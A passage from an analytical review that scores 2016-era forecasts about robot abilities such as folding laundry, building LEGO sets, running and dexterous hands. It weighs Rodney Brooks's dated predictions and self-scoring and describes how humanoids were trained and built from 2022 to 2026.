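The laundry forecast counts as not met. Nobody can rule out that a rich laboratory could have matched the shop worker within a year if it had wanted to, but several have plainly wanted to. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that raised $400 million in 2024, made laundry the showpiece of its first robot model. A laboratory that could fold clothes at a shop worker's speed would have good reason to show it. In August 2026 the People's Daily, quoted by ABC News, still described housekeeping robots as being in a "pilot and validation phase".

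The LEGO milestone is harder to judge because fewer teams have tried it. The survey mentioned a 2016 system that could join single large LEGO pieces. To meet the milestone, a robot must read picture instructions, find the right small part among hundreds, turn it the right way up and press it on without knocking off its neighbours. A robot that places each piece correctly 99.9% of the time would finish a 500-piece set without a mistake in only about 60% of attempts. It could complete more sets correctly if it noticed and repaired its errors.

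Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have come closest in some respects. In 2025 they presented software that designs a stable brick model from a written description, and two robot arms built some of the models. But the software uses only eight kinds of ordinary brick, and the arms hold a special tool for gripping and releasing LEGO. The 2016 wording excludes special hardware and requires "any" set, including those with gears, axles and tiny decorative parts. The forecast counts as not met, but with less confidence than for laundry, because a well-funded laboratory might have managed it if anyone had seen a reason to pay for it.

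### Why running came first

The respondents' order makes sense if they ranked the tasks by how impressive each would be in a person, since folding clothes like an average shop worker sounds easier than outrunning an Olympic champion. For a machine, the difference between average and elite runners matters much less, because its speed depends on its motors, batteries and balance. The human half-marathon record also improved by only about a minute between 2010 and 2026, while the fastest robot cut its time by more than two-thirds in a single year.

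Engineers could also use simulation to train robots to run. In 2021 researchers from ETH Zurich and the chip company Nvidia had 4,096 simulated four-legged robots practise walking at the same time, and the robots learned to cross flat ground in minutes. In one simulated hour, that many robots accumulate a total of 171 days of experience. Simulation works for this kind of training because a robot's legs are rigid parts of known size and weight, and the road pushes back in much the same way at every step. When a virtual robot falls over, the program restarts it.

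A shirt can crumple in countless ways, its folds hide parts of it, and its stiffness depends on the fabric. Simulators reproduce this poorly, so a robot that has learned to fold virtual shirts may fail with real ones. Developers therefore rely heavily on human demonstrations, which are slow to collect. OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a cube in simulation, but a cube is easier to simulate because it keeps its shape.

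Once the robots could balance at speed, the remaining problems were mostly engineering ones. China Today attributes the improvement in 2026 to stronger motors, better joints and better cooling. Some teams used liquid cooling, which lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80°C to about 60°C. A race also gives a hundred teams the same clear measure of progress. Folding has no comparable contest, and speed alone would be a poor measure of it, since a shop can't use a robot that folds quickly but tears one shirt in fifty.

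Respondents with more experience with robot hands might have ordered the tasks differently. Rodney Brooks, for example, did not expect dexterous hands to be generally available before 2030.

### Did the dates move?

Three later surveys repeated many of the questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote to researchers who had papers at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and analysed forecasts from 296 of them, most collected in autumn 2019. They asked about laundry and LEGO again but left out the race. Two other changes affect the comparison. A milestone now had to be "achieved and made public", which is a stricter test than feasibility, and the LEGO question allowed specialised hardware, which makes the task easier.

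Zhang and colleagues combined the answers in two ways. The first averages everyone's curves, as in 2016. The second takes the medians of the curves' two parameters, shape and scale, separately across respondents, so that a few extreme answers matter less.

| Task | Method | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Averaged curves | Early 2022 | Late 2025 |
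| Laundry | Median parameters | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
| LEGO | Averaged curves | Late 2024 | Late 2026 |
| LEGO | Median parameters | 2035 | 2028 |

By the original method, the forecast date for the laundry task moved almost four years later in just over three years, so experts in 2019 still thought it was about six years away, as they had in 2016. The stricter test may explain some of the shift. Five people answered the laundry question in both surveys, and their combined date moved five years later, but five people are too few to prove anything.

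Zhang and colleagues wrote that respondents had become more optimistic about LEGO, but this is true only by the second method. By the first, the LEGO forecast moved two years later. The second method puts the 2016 forecast in 2035, although the typical respondent that year gave LEGO roughly an even chance by 2026, whichever way the team asked. Because the method takes the two medians separately, it can produce a curve that resembles nobody's answer, and it seems to have done so here.

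Grace ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which paid 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals $50 each to take part. About 250 people answered each milestone question, so chance affected the results much less than in 2016. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast dates for the 32 milestones included in both moved one year earlier on average.

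Among respondents who named years, the forecast for the race moved about three and a half years earlier. The laundry forecast moved less than a year earlier and the LEGO forecast slightly later, both well within the range of chance. The researchers had evidently not concluded that better language models would soon make robots more dexterous, though they still expected laundry within ten years. A new question asked when a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence instruction, and the median answer was 17 years, or about 2040.

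The 2016 respondents did better on software than on robots. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged in February 2023 that ten of the 32 milestones had been met. The respondents' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, was 0.19, and it rose to 0.21 after he changed his judgment on two milestones. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Lengthening or shortening every forecast's timeline by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse.

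Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the respondents expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly, so his total combines errors in opposite directions. He relied on his own judgement about which milestones had been reached. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring a public result on the exact task, and counted only two milestones as met by January 2022.

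Since the survey, software has advanced faster than robots' manual skills. In 2016 the median forecast for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, was 2050, about 28 years after the median forecast for folding laundry. In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper.

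### Whole jobs

The survey also asked when machines could fully take over particular occupations, meaning that unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter test than a single task. As with the tasks, the question was about feasibility, not adoption. The median dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. All three are after December 2026, so none can be scored yet, but they are not equally plausible.

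Truck driving is due first and looks likely to miss its date. In the spring of 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with no one driving. It chose this motorway route, in a mostly dry climate, because it is easy. A truck driver also works in snow and on narrow city streets, secures loads and deals with breakdowns. The 50% date could still be a fair estimate for the driving itself on the best roads, but the survey's claim was broader.

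Forecasts for retail depended strongly on where respondents had studied. The median was 10 years among those with a first degree from an Asian university and 20 years among those with one from North America. The 10-year date passed in mid-2026, and no machine could do a shop assistant's job by then. In a clothes shop that job includes folding, which respondents had expected machines to master by early 2022. Asian-educated researchers also gave dates almost ten years earlier for surgeons, but the two groups nearly agreed on truck drivers.

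Surgery remains the most distant of the three, although the 2023 respondents who named years put it about six years earlier than those in 2022. In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without human help, succeeding every time. The robot was slower than a surgeon, and the organs came from dead animals, which do not bleed or breathe.

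The 2053 date also depends heavily on how the question was asked. According to AI Impacts, respondents asked for a year gave surgeons a 50% chance of being replaceable by 2046. Those asked for probabilities put the chance at 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2066.

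## Forecasts from unsolved engineering problems

The researchers in the 2016 survey estimated when each skill would be achieved without having to say what stood in the way, while Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, based his forecasts on the problems engineers had not yet solved. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

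By December 2026, no robot had arrived before the earliest date Brooks gave for it. This is limited evidence of skill, because only two of his eight earliest dates for robots had passed, and someone who answered "not yet" to every question would have scored the same. His reasons are more useful than his hit rate because they explain why robots with hands and legs lagged so far behind robots with wheels.

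### From obstacle to date

Brooks sorts inventions by how far they have already been developed. If nobody has shown an invention working in a laboratory, he considers it a very long way off, even when the physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, he considers it a long way off. If many people already use some version of it, he thinks it may come fairly soon, provided there is demand for it.

Electric cars were easy by this test, because carmakers had been making brakes, seats and windscreen wipers for a century. The hyperloop, a proposal to send passengers in capsules through near-vacuum tubes, was hard because it had many unsolved problems, including how to reach people in a capsule stuck a hundred miles from a station.

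For several robots, he gave a separate year for each stage. He predicted that a robot that could get around almost any American home would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The separate years let readers start checking the forecast early. If no laboratory has shown the robot by 2029, an expensive product in 2030 is very unlikely.

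Brooks himself pointed out that his method produces dates that are too early because it counts only technical obstacles. For example, engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. No technical obstacle remained, yet at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried only about 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the kind. Brooks wrote that his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010.

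The list followed an essay of September 2017 in which Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes in forecasts about AI and robots:

- People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, an adage he credits to the futurist Roy Amara.
- They imagine a future machine so far beyond present ones that it seems to have no limits.
- They see a machine do one task and assume it has the general ability a person would need for that task.
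- They take words such as "learn" and "understand" in their full human sense.
- They expect exponential growth to continue.
- They picture one invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as films do.
- They expect hardware to spread as fast as software.

Robot videos most encourage the mistake of inferring general ability from a single performance. A person who can run a half marathon in under an hour can certainly cross a cluttered living room, so people naturally expect the same of the robot that ran one that fast in 2026. Rodney Brooks uses the iPod to illustrate a second mistake, assuming that exponential growth will continue. Between 2003 and 2007 the memory that $400 bought doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Growth stopped once the device could hold anyone's music collection.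 The IFR made this second mistake two years after Brooks's essay, when it projected a million professional service robots for 2022.

### Eight dates

| Forecast | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | Trials stopped at the doorstep | Met on time |
| A laboratory robot gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 | Nobody showed one before 2026 | Met on time |
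| Companies deploy robots that carry parcels indoors | 2028 | None in service | Not yet due |
| A robot gives old people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Carers operate aids that do one task each | Not yet due |
| Dexterous hands are generally available | 2030, and by 2040 | Many-jointed hands on sale, with little dexterity | Not yet due |
| Expensive robot that gets around almost any US home | 2030 | None | Not yet due |
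| Affordable version of the same robot | 2035 | None | Not yet due |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | No agreed test | Cannot be scored |

**Parcels.** In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had given a plausible demonstration of the parcel task. That is slightly too strong, because in 2025 the Swiss company RIVR tested a wheeled, four-legged robot in Austin, Texas, that climbed steps and left parcels at the door, accompanied by an employee. But the forecast requires the parcel to end up inside the house, so somebody or something has to open the door. Food-delivery robots fall further short, since Brooks counts three people in each delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by for trouble.

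**Care of old people.** Brooks wrote in the same post that nobody had repeatably demonstrated a robot doing even one task, such as getting someone out of bed. In January he had reported that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots for single tasks, so he seems to have since raised his standard. Japanese care homes do use machines that help residents stand or move to a wheelchair, but a carer operates them. His forecast was about one robot that could do several such jobs. In 2018 he expected single-task machines to come first and joked that old people's houses would soon be cluttered with robots.

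**Hands.** People may disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast for hands came true, because Brooks never said what "dexterous" means. When a reader asked for a test in 2018, he replied that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it. Companies already sell hands with 20 joints, and a lenient judge could call them dexterous and generally available. Brooks later described a more useful test, in which the robot reaches into a bag without looking, tells the objects apart by touch, and pulls out the right one.

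**Dogs.** This forecast is worded worse, since a robot only has to "seem" as attentive as a dog. In 2018, one of his readers pointed out that this lets developers take shortcuts, and expected people to have pet-like relationships with robots within five years.

Brooks's earliest dates have held, but in January 2026 he concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In July he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger", because no laboratory had shown the capability. A late robot cannot disprove a "no earlier than" forecast, so he evidently also treats the years as rough estimates of when the robots will come. On that reading, most of the dates look too early.

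He now allows more than ten years between a convincing laboratory demonstration and the first profitable use, whereas his 2018 list allowed four years for the home robot. If someone demonstrated that robot in December 2026, the first profitable one would come after 2036 under his newer rule.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid demonstration, and that even software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had believed they were in all of his examples. This is a poor answer, because a common belief can still be true, and ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of users within three years. But its users already owned the phones and computers it ran on. People don't already own robot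 bodies that only need new software, so his estimate is more convincing for robots than for programs.

### Why hands are hard

Most robot hands in use have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

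Suction cups have improved much more. A soft cup moulds to the surface it touches, so the software only has to choose a spot and an angle. Shippers have also switched to plastic bags that suction does not tear, but none of this helps with tasks such as striking a match.

Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed only her fingertips, she needed about four times as long, although she could still see, move her fingers normally and feel forces in her muscles. She repeatedly failed to pick a match out of the box, could not pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled with the match she finally got hold of.

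Each fingertip has about 1,000 touch receptors. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in pressure, and one type detects the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

A robot needs this information because the right grip depends on things a camera can't see. To hold a 300-gram glass, two fingers must each press with about 2.5 newtons if the friction coefficient between glass and finger is 0.6, or about 5 newtons if the glass is wet and friction halves. The two grips look the same on video. A person feels the wet glass begin to slide and squeezes harder within a fraction of a second.

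Brooks's main objection to how companies train humanoids is that the training data contains little information about touch. In 2025 Figure AI announced that it would teach its robots new skills from video of people doing things. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked up objects. Such recordings show where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Other teams have a person steer the robot, which at least records the robot's own movements, but the person usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, estimates from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for handling towels, which also need little force and give way when the gripper is slightly off.

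Brooks anticipates the objection that learning systems mastered speech, images and text after researchers stopped trying to write the rules by hand. He answers that engineers had prepared the input in each case. Speech systems typically cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs and discard much of the rest. Image systems preserve which points lie next to each other, and language models begin with text already divided into common word fragments. People had been recording sound, pictures and writing for generations, but they have no established way to record a touch and play it back, so developers do not yet know what input a learning system for hands should receive.

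One group working on this, led by Pulkit Agrawal at MIT, fixed a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact.

Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a "policy", a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan, such as finding the match, turning it and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step and tell when to start the next.

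Brooks's case has two gaps. The first is that vision can replace some of what fingertips do. In 2018 OpenAI's robot hand turned a block in its fingers using cameras and no touch sensing, and the company concluded that such tasks did not require touch, though a block in plain view is an easy case. A reader also pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her hands work very differently from other people's and that she could not do most factory jobs at normal speed. The second gap is that his claim is narrower than his title. When another reader suggested infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors, Brooks said he was not arguing against any of those. He meant that ordinary video alone would fail, so a company could avoid the problem by adding sensors.

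### When a walking robot falls

His second technical argument concerns legs. People use little energy to walk because their bodies are springy. Tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next, and unpowered legged machines can even walk down a gentle slope. Commercial humanoids are stiff, and powerful motors keep them upright. When the robot starts to tip, it quickly puts a lot of energy into its legs, then removes it by pushing against the ground. If it falls anyway, the legs may swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is nearby.

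Visitors often stand right next to small humanoids, which look safe, but a larger robot of the same design releases far more energy when it falls. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes its volume, and therefore its mass, eight times larger. Brooks uses this factor to estimate how much more energy the larger robot needs to keep its balance. The energy released in a fall grows 16-fold, because the weight also drops twice as far. A 10-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 45 centimetres up releases about 44 joules when it topples, while the same design at 80 kilograms and 90 centimetres releases about 700. That is about 18 times the kinetic energy of the larger robot walking at one metre a second.

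Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He once stood too close to Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell, and says he has not gone near a walking one since.

The usual emergency stop on an industrial robot is a red button that cuts power to the motors. This stops an arm on a pedestal but makes a balancing robot collapse. The arms made by Rodney Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, braked themselves when the power went off, but nobody has found an equivalent for a robot on two legs.

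Makers have responded by building lighter humanoids. Brooks agrees that these are safer, but a light robot cannot support a frail person, and home care is one of the main reasons companies give for the human shape. The makers of the Japanese lifting robot Robear faced the same conflict.

At least one competing forecast has a date, September 2027. A commenter on the September 2025 essay, writing as a member of Digit's team, said that Digit already works in areas closed to people and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could work safely among people in industry. Brooks told him not to hold his breath.

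### Brooks as his own judge

Brooks chooses, words and scores his own forecasts. In July 2026 he scored both of his 2028 robot forecasts as correct, 18 months early, because eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He is very likely right, because a company that had no reliable prototype in mid-2026 would have to develop, test, certify and sell the robot by the end of 2027. But progress can speed up suddenly. For example, the fastest humanoid cut its half-marathon time by more than two-thirds in a year. Scoring the forecasts early also adds no evidence, so the table keeps both as "not yet due".

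A more serious problem is how Brooks treats robots with human helpers. In January 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for products that seem to do what companies promised but rely on people the companies don't mention. The distinction is reasonable, and this survey uses a similar one, "met in a narrower form". But applying it unevenly can keep a forecast from being counted as wrong.

His forecasts for driverless taxis show the risk. In 2018 he wrote that no such service would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026 he relaxed the definition to include Waymo, whose cars get remote human help, and still declared himself right, since Waymo was heading for only ten cities that year. He also forecast that no driverless taxi in a major city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Under the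 relaxed definition, Waymo's service in San Francisco comes close to disproving that forecast, but he still lists it as open. He has some grounds for this, because on a trip in August 2026 a Waymo would not take him to his house, although the app had said it would and he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Even so, he applied the relaxed definition to the forecast that would be right under either definition.

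In a Hacker News discussion of Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader thought his standard for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would satisfy it. Another wanted him to put his forecasts on an independent platform such as Metaculus. An independent platform would also catch small errors. His July 2026 table gives 2021 as the original earliest year for a first driverless taxi service, while the 2018 list says 2022, which is probably a copying slip.

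He seems biased against new technology more than in his own favour. In 2018 he expected that by 2025 there would be products that could hold a conversation with long-term context and without falling into obvious patterns. In January 2026 he judged this forecast too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory of their own. ChatGPT had been able to draw on earlier conversations since 2025, so a more lenient judge might have counted the forecast as correct.

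He also has a commercial interest in skepticism about humanoids. His company Robust.AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he reports that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over such work. He has a contrarian streak as well. In *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz quotes him from a 1997 film saying that he looks for what everyone assumes and negates it. But he made the 2018 forecasts before both the humanoid boom and Robust.AI. Rethink was still selling arms with grippers when he wrote that widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years, a claim unlikely to help its sales.

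### Compared with always saying "not yet"

A second forecaster who said in 2018 that none of the robots on the same list would ever arrive would, like Brooks, have two correct answers out of two in December 2026. Distinguishing their records would require probabilities. If "no earlier than" allows a 10% chance that a robot arrives sooner, Brooks's Brier penalty is 0.01 for each robot that does not arrive early, while the second forecaster's is zero. Over ten such forecasts with no early arrivals, Brooks does slightly worse, with a total of 0.10 against 0. If one robot does arrive early, his total is 0.90 and the other forecaster's is 1.00. The two tie if one robot in twenty arrives early, so Brooks scores better if early arrivals are more common than that, though there have been none so far.

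Brooks also predicted when some advances would arrive. He gave 2040 as a deadline for dexterous hands. He predicted that something beyond deep learning would become the generally accepted next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that its key ideas would already be in print by 2018. He counts large language models as that thing, although they are themselves a form of deep learning, and admits he was lucky with the year. In a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) called the present a golden age for putting robots to work. He noted that phones had made cameras and motion sensors cheap, and that electric scooters had done the same for strong motors and batteries. Scooter motors suit robots that roll, which is consistent with the kinds of robots that have sold.

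His 2018 robot list omits those robots. It also doesn't forecast how many carriers or floor cleaners people would buy, though such machines made up most of the growth that followed. Someone who used the list to choose investments would have avoided expensive mistakes but would not have found a success like Amazon's. Listing obstacles helps predict which products will be late, but it is much less useful for predicting which feasible products customers will want.

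Brooks's forecasts are most informative where other people publicly promised something sooner. The 2013 roadmap set 2028 as the date for a hand with nearly human touch, two years before Brooks's earliest date for dexterous hands. Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025.

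### Demonstrations that might contradict him

Brooks calls much of what companies show "humanoid theater". He argues that the "homes" in their videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. The robots that dance and somersault have practised on that kind of hard floor, he says, and a towel or a sheet of cardboard on it would be a hazard. He also objects that the robots in the videos handle objects on their own, but whenever he sees this in person, a remote operator is involved.

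Some of his objections have not held up. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves. But researchers at the University of Illinois had shown a small humanoid standing up unaided in early 2025, and that summer the Chinese company UBTech showed one changing its own battery.

Some demonstrations come closer to his dated forecasts but don't disprove them, because he allowed for a laboratory demonstration from 2026 onwards. In January 2026 the Chinese company Roborock showed a robot vacuum on wheeled legs that climbs stairs, one of the obstacles in an American home, though clutter remains a problem. Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes addresses the complaint about film sets, but its 56% success rate is too low for a product. Companies now sell humanoids for the home, but to disprove his 2030 date, one would have to work in almost any house, including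 those with steps.

The third demonstration concerns hands. Brooks had praised a list of everyday challenges that Holson wrote in September 2025, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. That December, Physical Intelligence tried tasks from the list and succeeded at several, such as turning a key in a lock, though far from every time. Its robots had simple two-jaw grippers and had learned from people steering them. These results are the best evidence against Brooks's view of training, since they suggest that robots can learn tasks involving delicate contact from data that includes little or no touch information. They do not show that robots can do these tasks as dependably as an eight-year-old, which was Holson's standard. Brooks predicts that the hands companies deploy will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His prediction still allows for many useful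 robots before then, and he expects many of those to have two-fingered grippers and wheels but still be called humanoids.

### The people behind the robot

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, based a related forecast on his study of machines already in use. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) argues that people will stay involved in the work of robots, and that the best machines will let them decide how much to hand over. He had seen this involvement first-hand with Jason, an undersea robot that explored shipwrecks. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), an extract from the book, describes a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a data logger working in the ship's control room, often with ten or twenty scientists and others watching. Even when Jason held its depth "automatically", a computer on the ship did the calculating.

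Hathaway's review of Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves* lists three beliefs that Mindell calls myths: that machines advance from direct control through remote control to full autonomy, that they replace workers one for one, and that a robot can operate entirely on its own. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, Mindell made the more easily checked claim that engineers repeatedly add human controls at critical moments as systems move from the laboratory into the field.

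That forecast has held up well for robots with arms. Weave Robotics sells a laundry-folding machine that remote workers help when it gets stuck, and the IFR found that humanoids in use in 2025 often needed teleoperation. The forecast also holds for driverless taxis. Brooks counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers, a separate team sends the cars instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open.

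Mindell underestimated how well robots could work without direct human control. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, he expected fully autonomous vehicles only in controlled places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases. Waymo now carries passengers through ordinary city traffic. Its remote helpers advise the cars but do not steer them, which is more autonomy than he seems to have expected. He also said that each of the 30 to 40 examples in his book showed human judgement tempering autonomy. Robot vacuum cleaners are an exception to that pattern, since tens of millions of them clean floors unsupervised each year, although their owners may pick up the cables first. His forecast cannot be scored because it had no date and he told the magazine he hoped the likely future was the one he was arguing for.

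Remote help works well only while robots need it at different times. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 people can keep up. If every car suddenly needs ten minutes an hour, the fleet needs about 167 people. Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened the traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but some stopped to ask a person for confirmation, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked junctions. Robots in homes or hospitals could also all get stuck at once, for instance after a faulty software update.

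Brooks's own warehouse robots have no remote operators. They drive themselves around people, and any worker can grab the handlebar and move one with a light push, however heavy its load. These robots are about as close as any on sale to the "perfect five" that Mindell recommended, the middle of a ten-point scale from manual control to full autonomy, where a person can take over or let go at any moment.

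## What the humanoid robots of 2022 to 2026 change

While Brooks's company was selling warehouse carts, others were raising billions of dollars for humanoids. Makers probably shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Many of the failed forecasts were for similar machines, so they may have been wrong only about the timing.

The robots forecast for factories and warehouses are probably just late. Humanoids now walk dependably and can learn simple handling jobs, and a few have done one such job for months. It is still unclear whether home robots are also just late, because those on offer rely on remote operators. Even where the robots are only late, most forecasters had expected them to be developed differently.

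### Humanoids in 2015

The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals of June 2015 are the best measure of what humanoids could do when forecasters were writing. DARPA started the contest because no robot had been able to help much after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, according to Science News. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, from driving a vehicle to cutting a hole in a wall. The robots ran on their own batteries, and the organisers severely degraded their radio links, according to the US Defense Department's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). Operators therefore could not steer every movement.

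DRC-HUBO, from the South Korean university KAIST, won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, or about five and a half minutes per task. A robot from the Florida institute IHMC took 50 minutes 26 seconds. Spice (2015) reported in *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge* that Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP took 55 minutes 15 seconds.

Two of those three robots avoided walking where they could. DRC-HUBO knelt and rolled on wheels attached to its knees. Its designer chose them because they were the simplest solution he could think of, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge*. CHIMP drove on tracks built into its four limbs. Many of the robots that did walk fell over. Crowe (2015), in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, found the event underwhelming and concluded that expectations had been too high.

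### Learning to walk in simulation

In 2015 most teams controlled a robot's legs with explicit calculations. The software planned where each foot would land, worked out how the robot's weight had to shift, and calculated the force for every joint hundreds of times a second. If the floor was two centimetres lower than the software assumed, the robot could fall.

Engineers now usually let a neural network learn to walk, in roughly these steps:

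1. They build a simulated copy of the robot.
2. The network receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed the robot should walk at. It outputs a target position for each joint, typically 50 times a second.
3. A training program gives the network points for keeping to the speed and deducts points for falling or wasting energy. It then adjusts the network to score higher. This is called reinforcement learning.
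4. Each simulated copy gets a slightly different weight, motor strength and floor friction, and the program gives it random shoves.
5. The engineers load the finished network onto the real robot, often with no further training.

The fourth step matters most because no simulation matches a real robot exactly. A network that can walk in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulated bodies will probably be able to walk in the real one. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had trained Agility's Digit this way and tested it outdoors for a week without a fall.

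Robot developers were already using simulation in 2013, when DARPA's contest began with a round held entirely in software, according to Asia Research News. The teams used the simulator to test programs that people had written. A decade later, developers were also using simulators to train the programs.

### Learning to use hands from people

Simulation works less well for hands, so developers mostly teach robots to handle objects by demonstration, as Stanford did with its shrimp-cooking robot. A neural network learns to predict each movement from the camera images.

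Errors build up because a slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where the next prediction is worse. In 2023 the Stanford group reduced this problem by having the network predict about 100 movements at once, which is two seconds of motion. In an eight-second task the network then makes four predictions instead of 400, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

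A robot trained only on demonstrations is limited to what its operators showed it. Vision-language-action (VLA) models address this by starting with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example. It represented each small arm movement as a few whole numbers from 0 to 255, covering position, rotation and the gripper, so it could output a movement the same way it outputs a sentence. On objects and surroundings missing from the robot's own training data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

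In July 2026 Google DeepMind extended the method to the whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In the company's own tests, the humanoid Apollo picked things up from a shelf in 76% of attempts and from the floor in 46%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a task with a dustpan in 32%.

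Apollo unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Unscrewing needs a grip and a twist, while screwing a bulb in also requires finding the thread, which people do largely by feel. The gap is consistent with Brooks's argument about the lack of touch data, though a single pair of tasks can't prove it.

The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. Google DeepMind reported that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than earlier baselines on more than 200 tasks, and that it was 20% to 30% faster, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). That is fast progress for less than four months, but even if the new model doubled the success rate with the dustpan, the robot would still fail about one time in three.

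### Cheaper motors and Chinese suppliers

Robot joints also changed. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a gearbox trades speed for force. The gearbox also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt from outside the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. With 100:1 gearing, typical of many earlier humanoids, a foot that hits the floor meets 10,000 times the motor's own inertia. With 10:1 gearing the factor is only 100, so landing is much gentler on the gears. At this lower ratio, the motor's current is also a fairly accurate measure of how hard the foot is pushing, which can remove the need for a force sensor.

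Joints with lower gear ratios need stronger motors. Designers used wide, flat motors like those drone makers were already buying in quantity. Low-geared joints also have less friction, which makes them easier to simulate, so the new motors suited the new way of training robots to walk.

Prices fell far below those of the 2015 prototypes. The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

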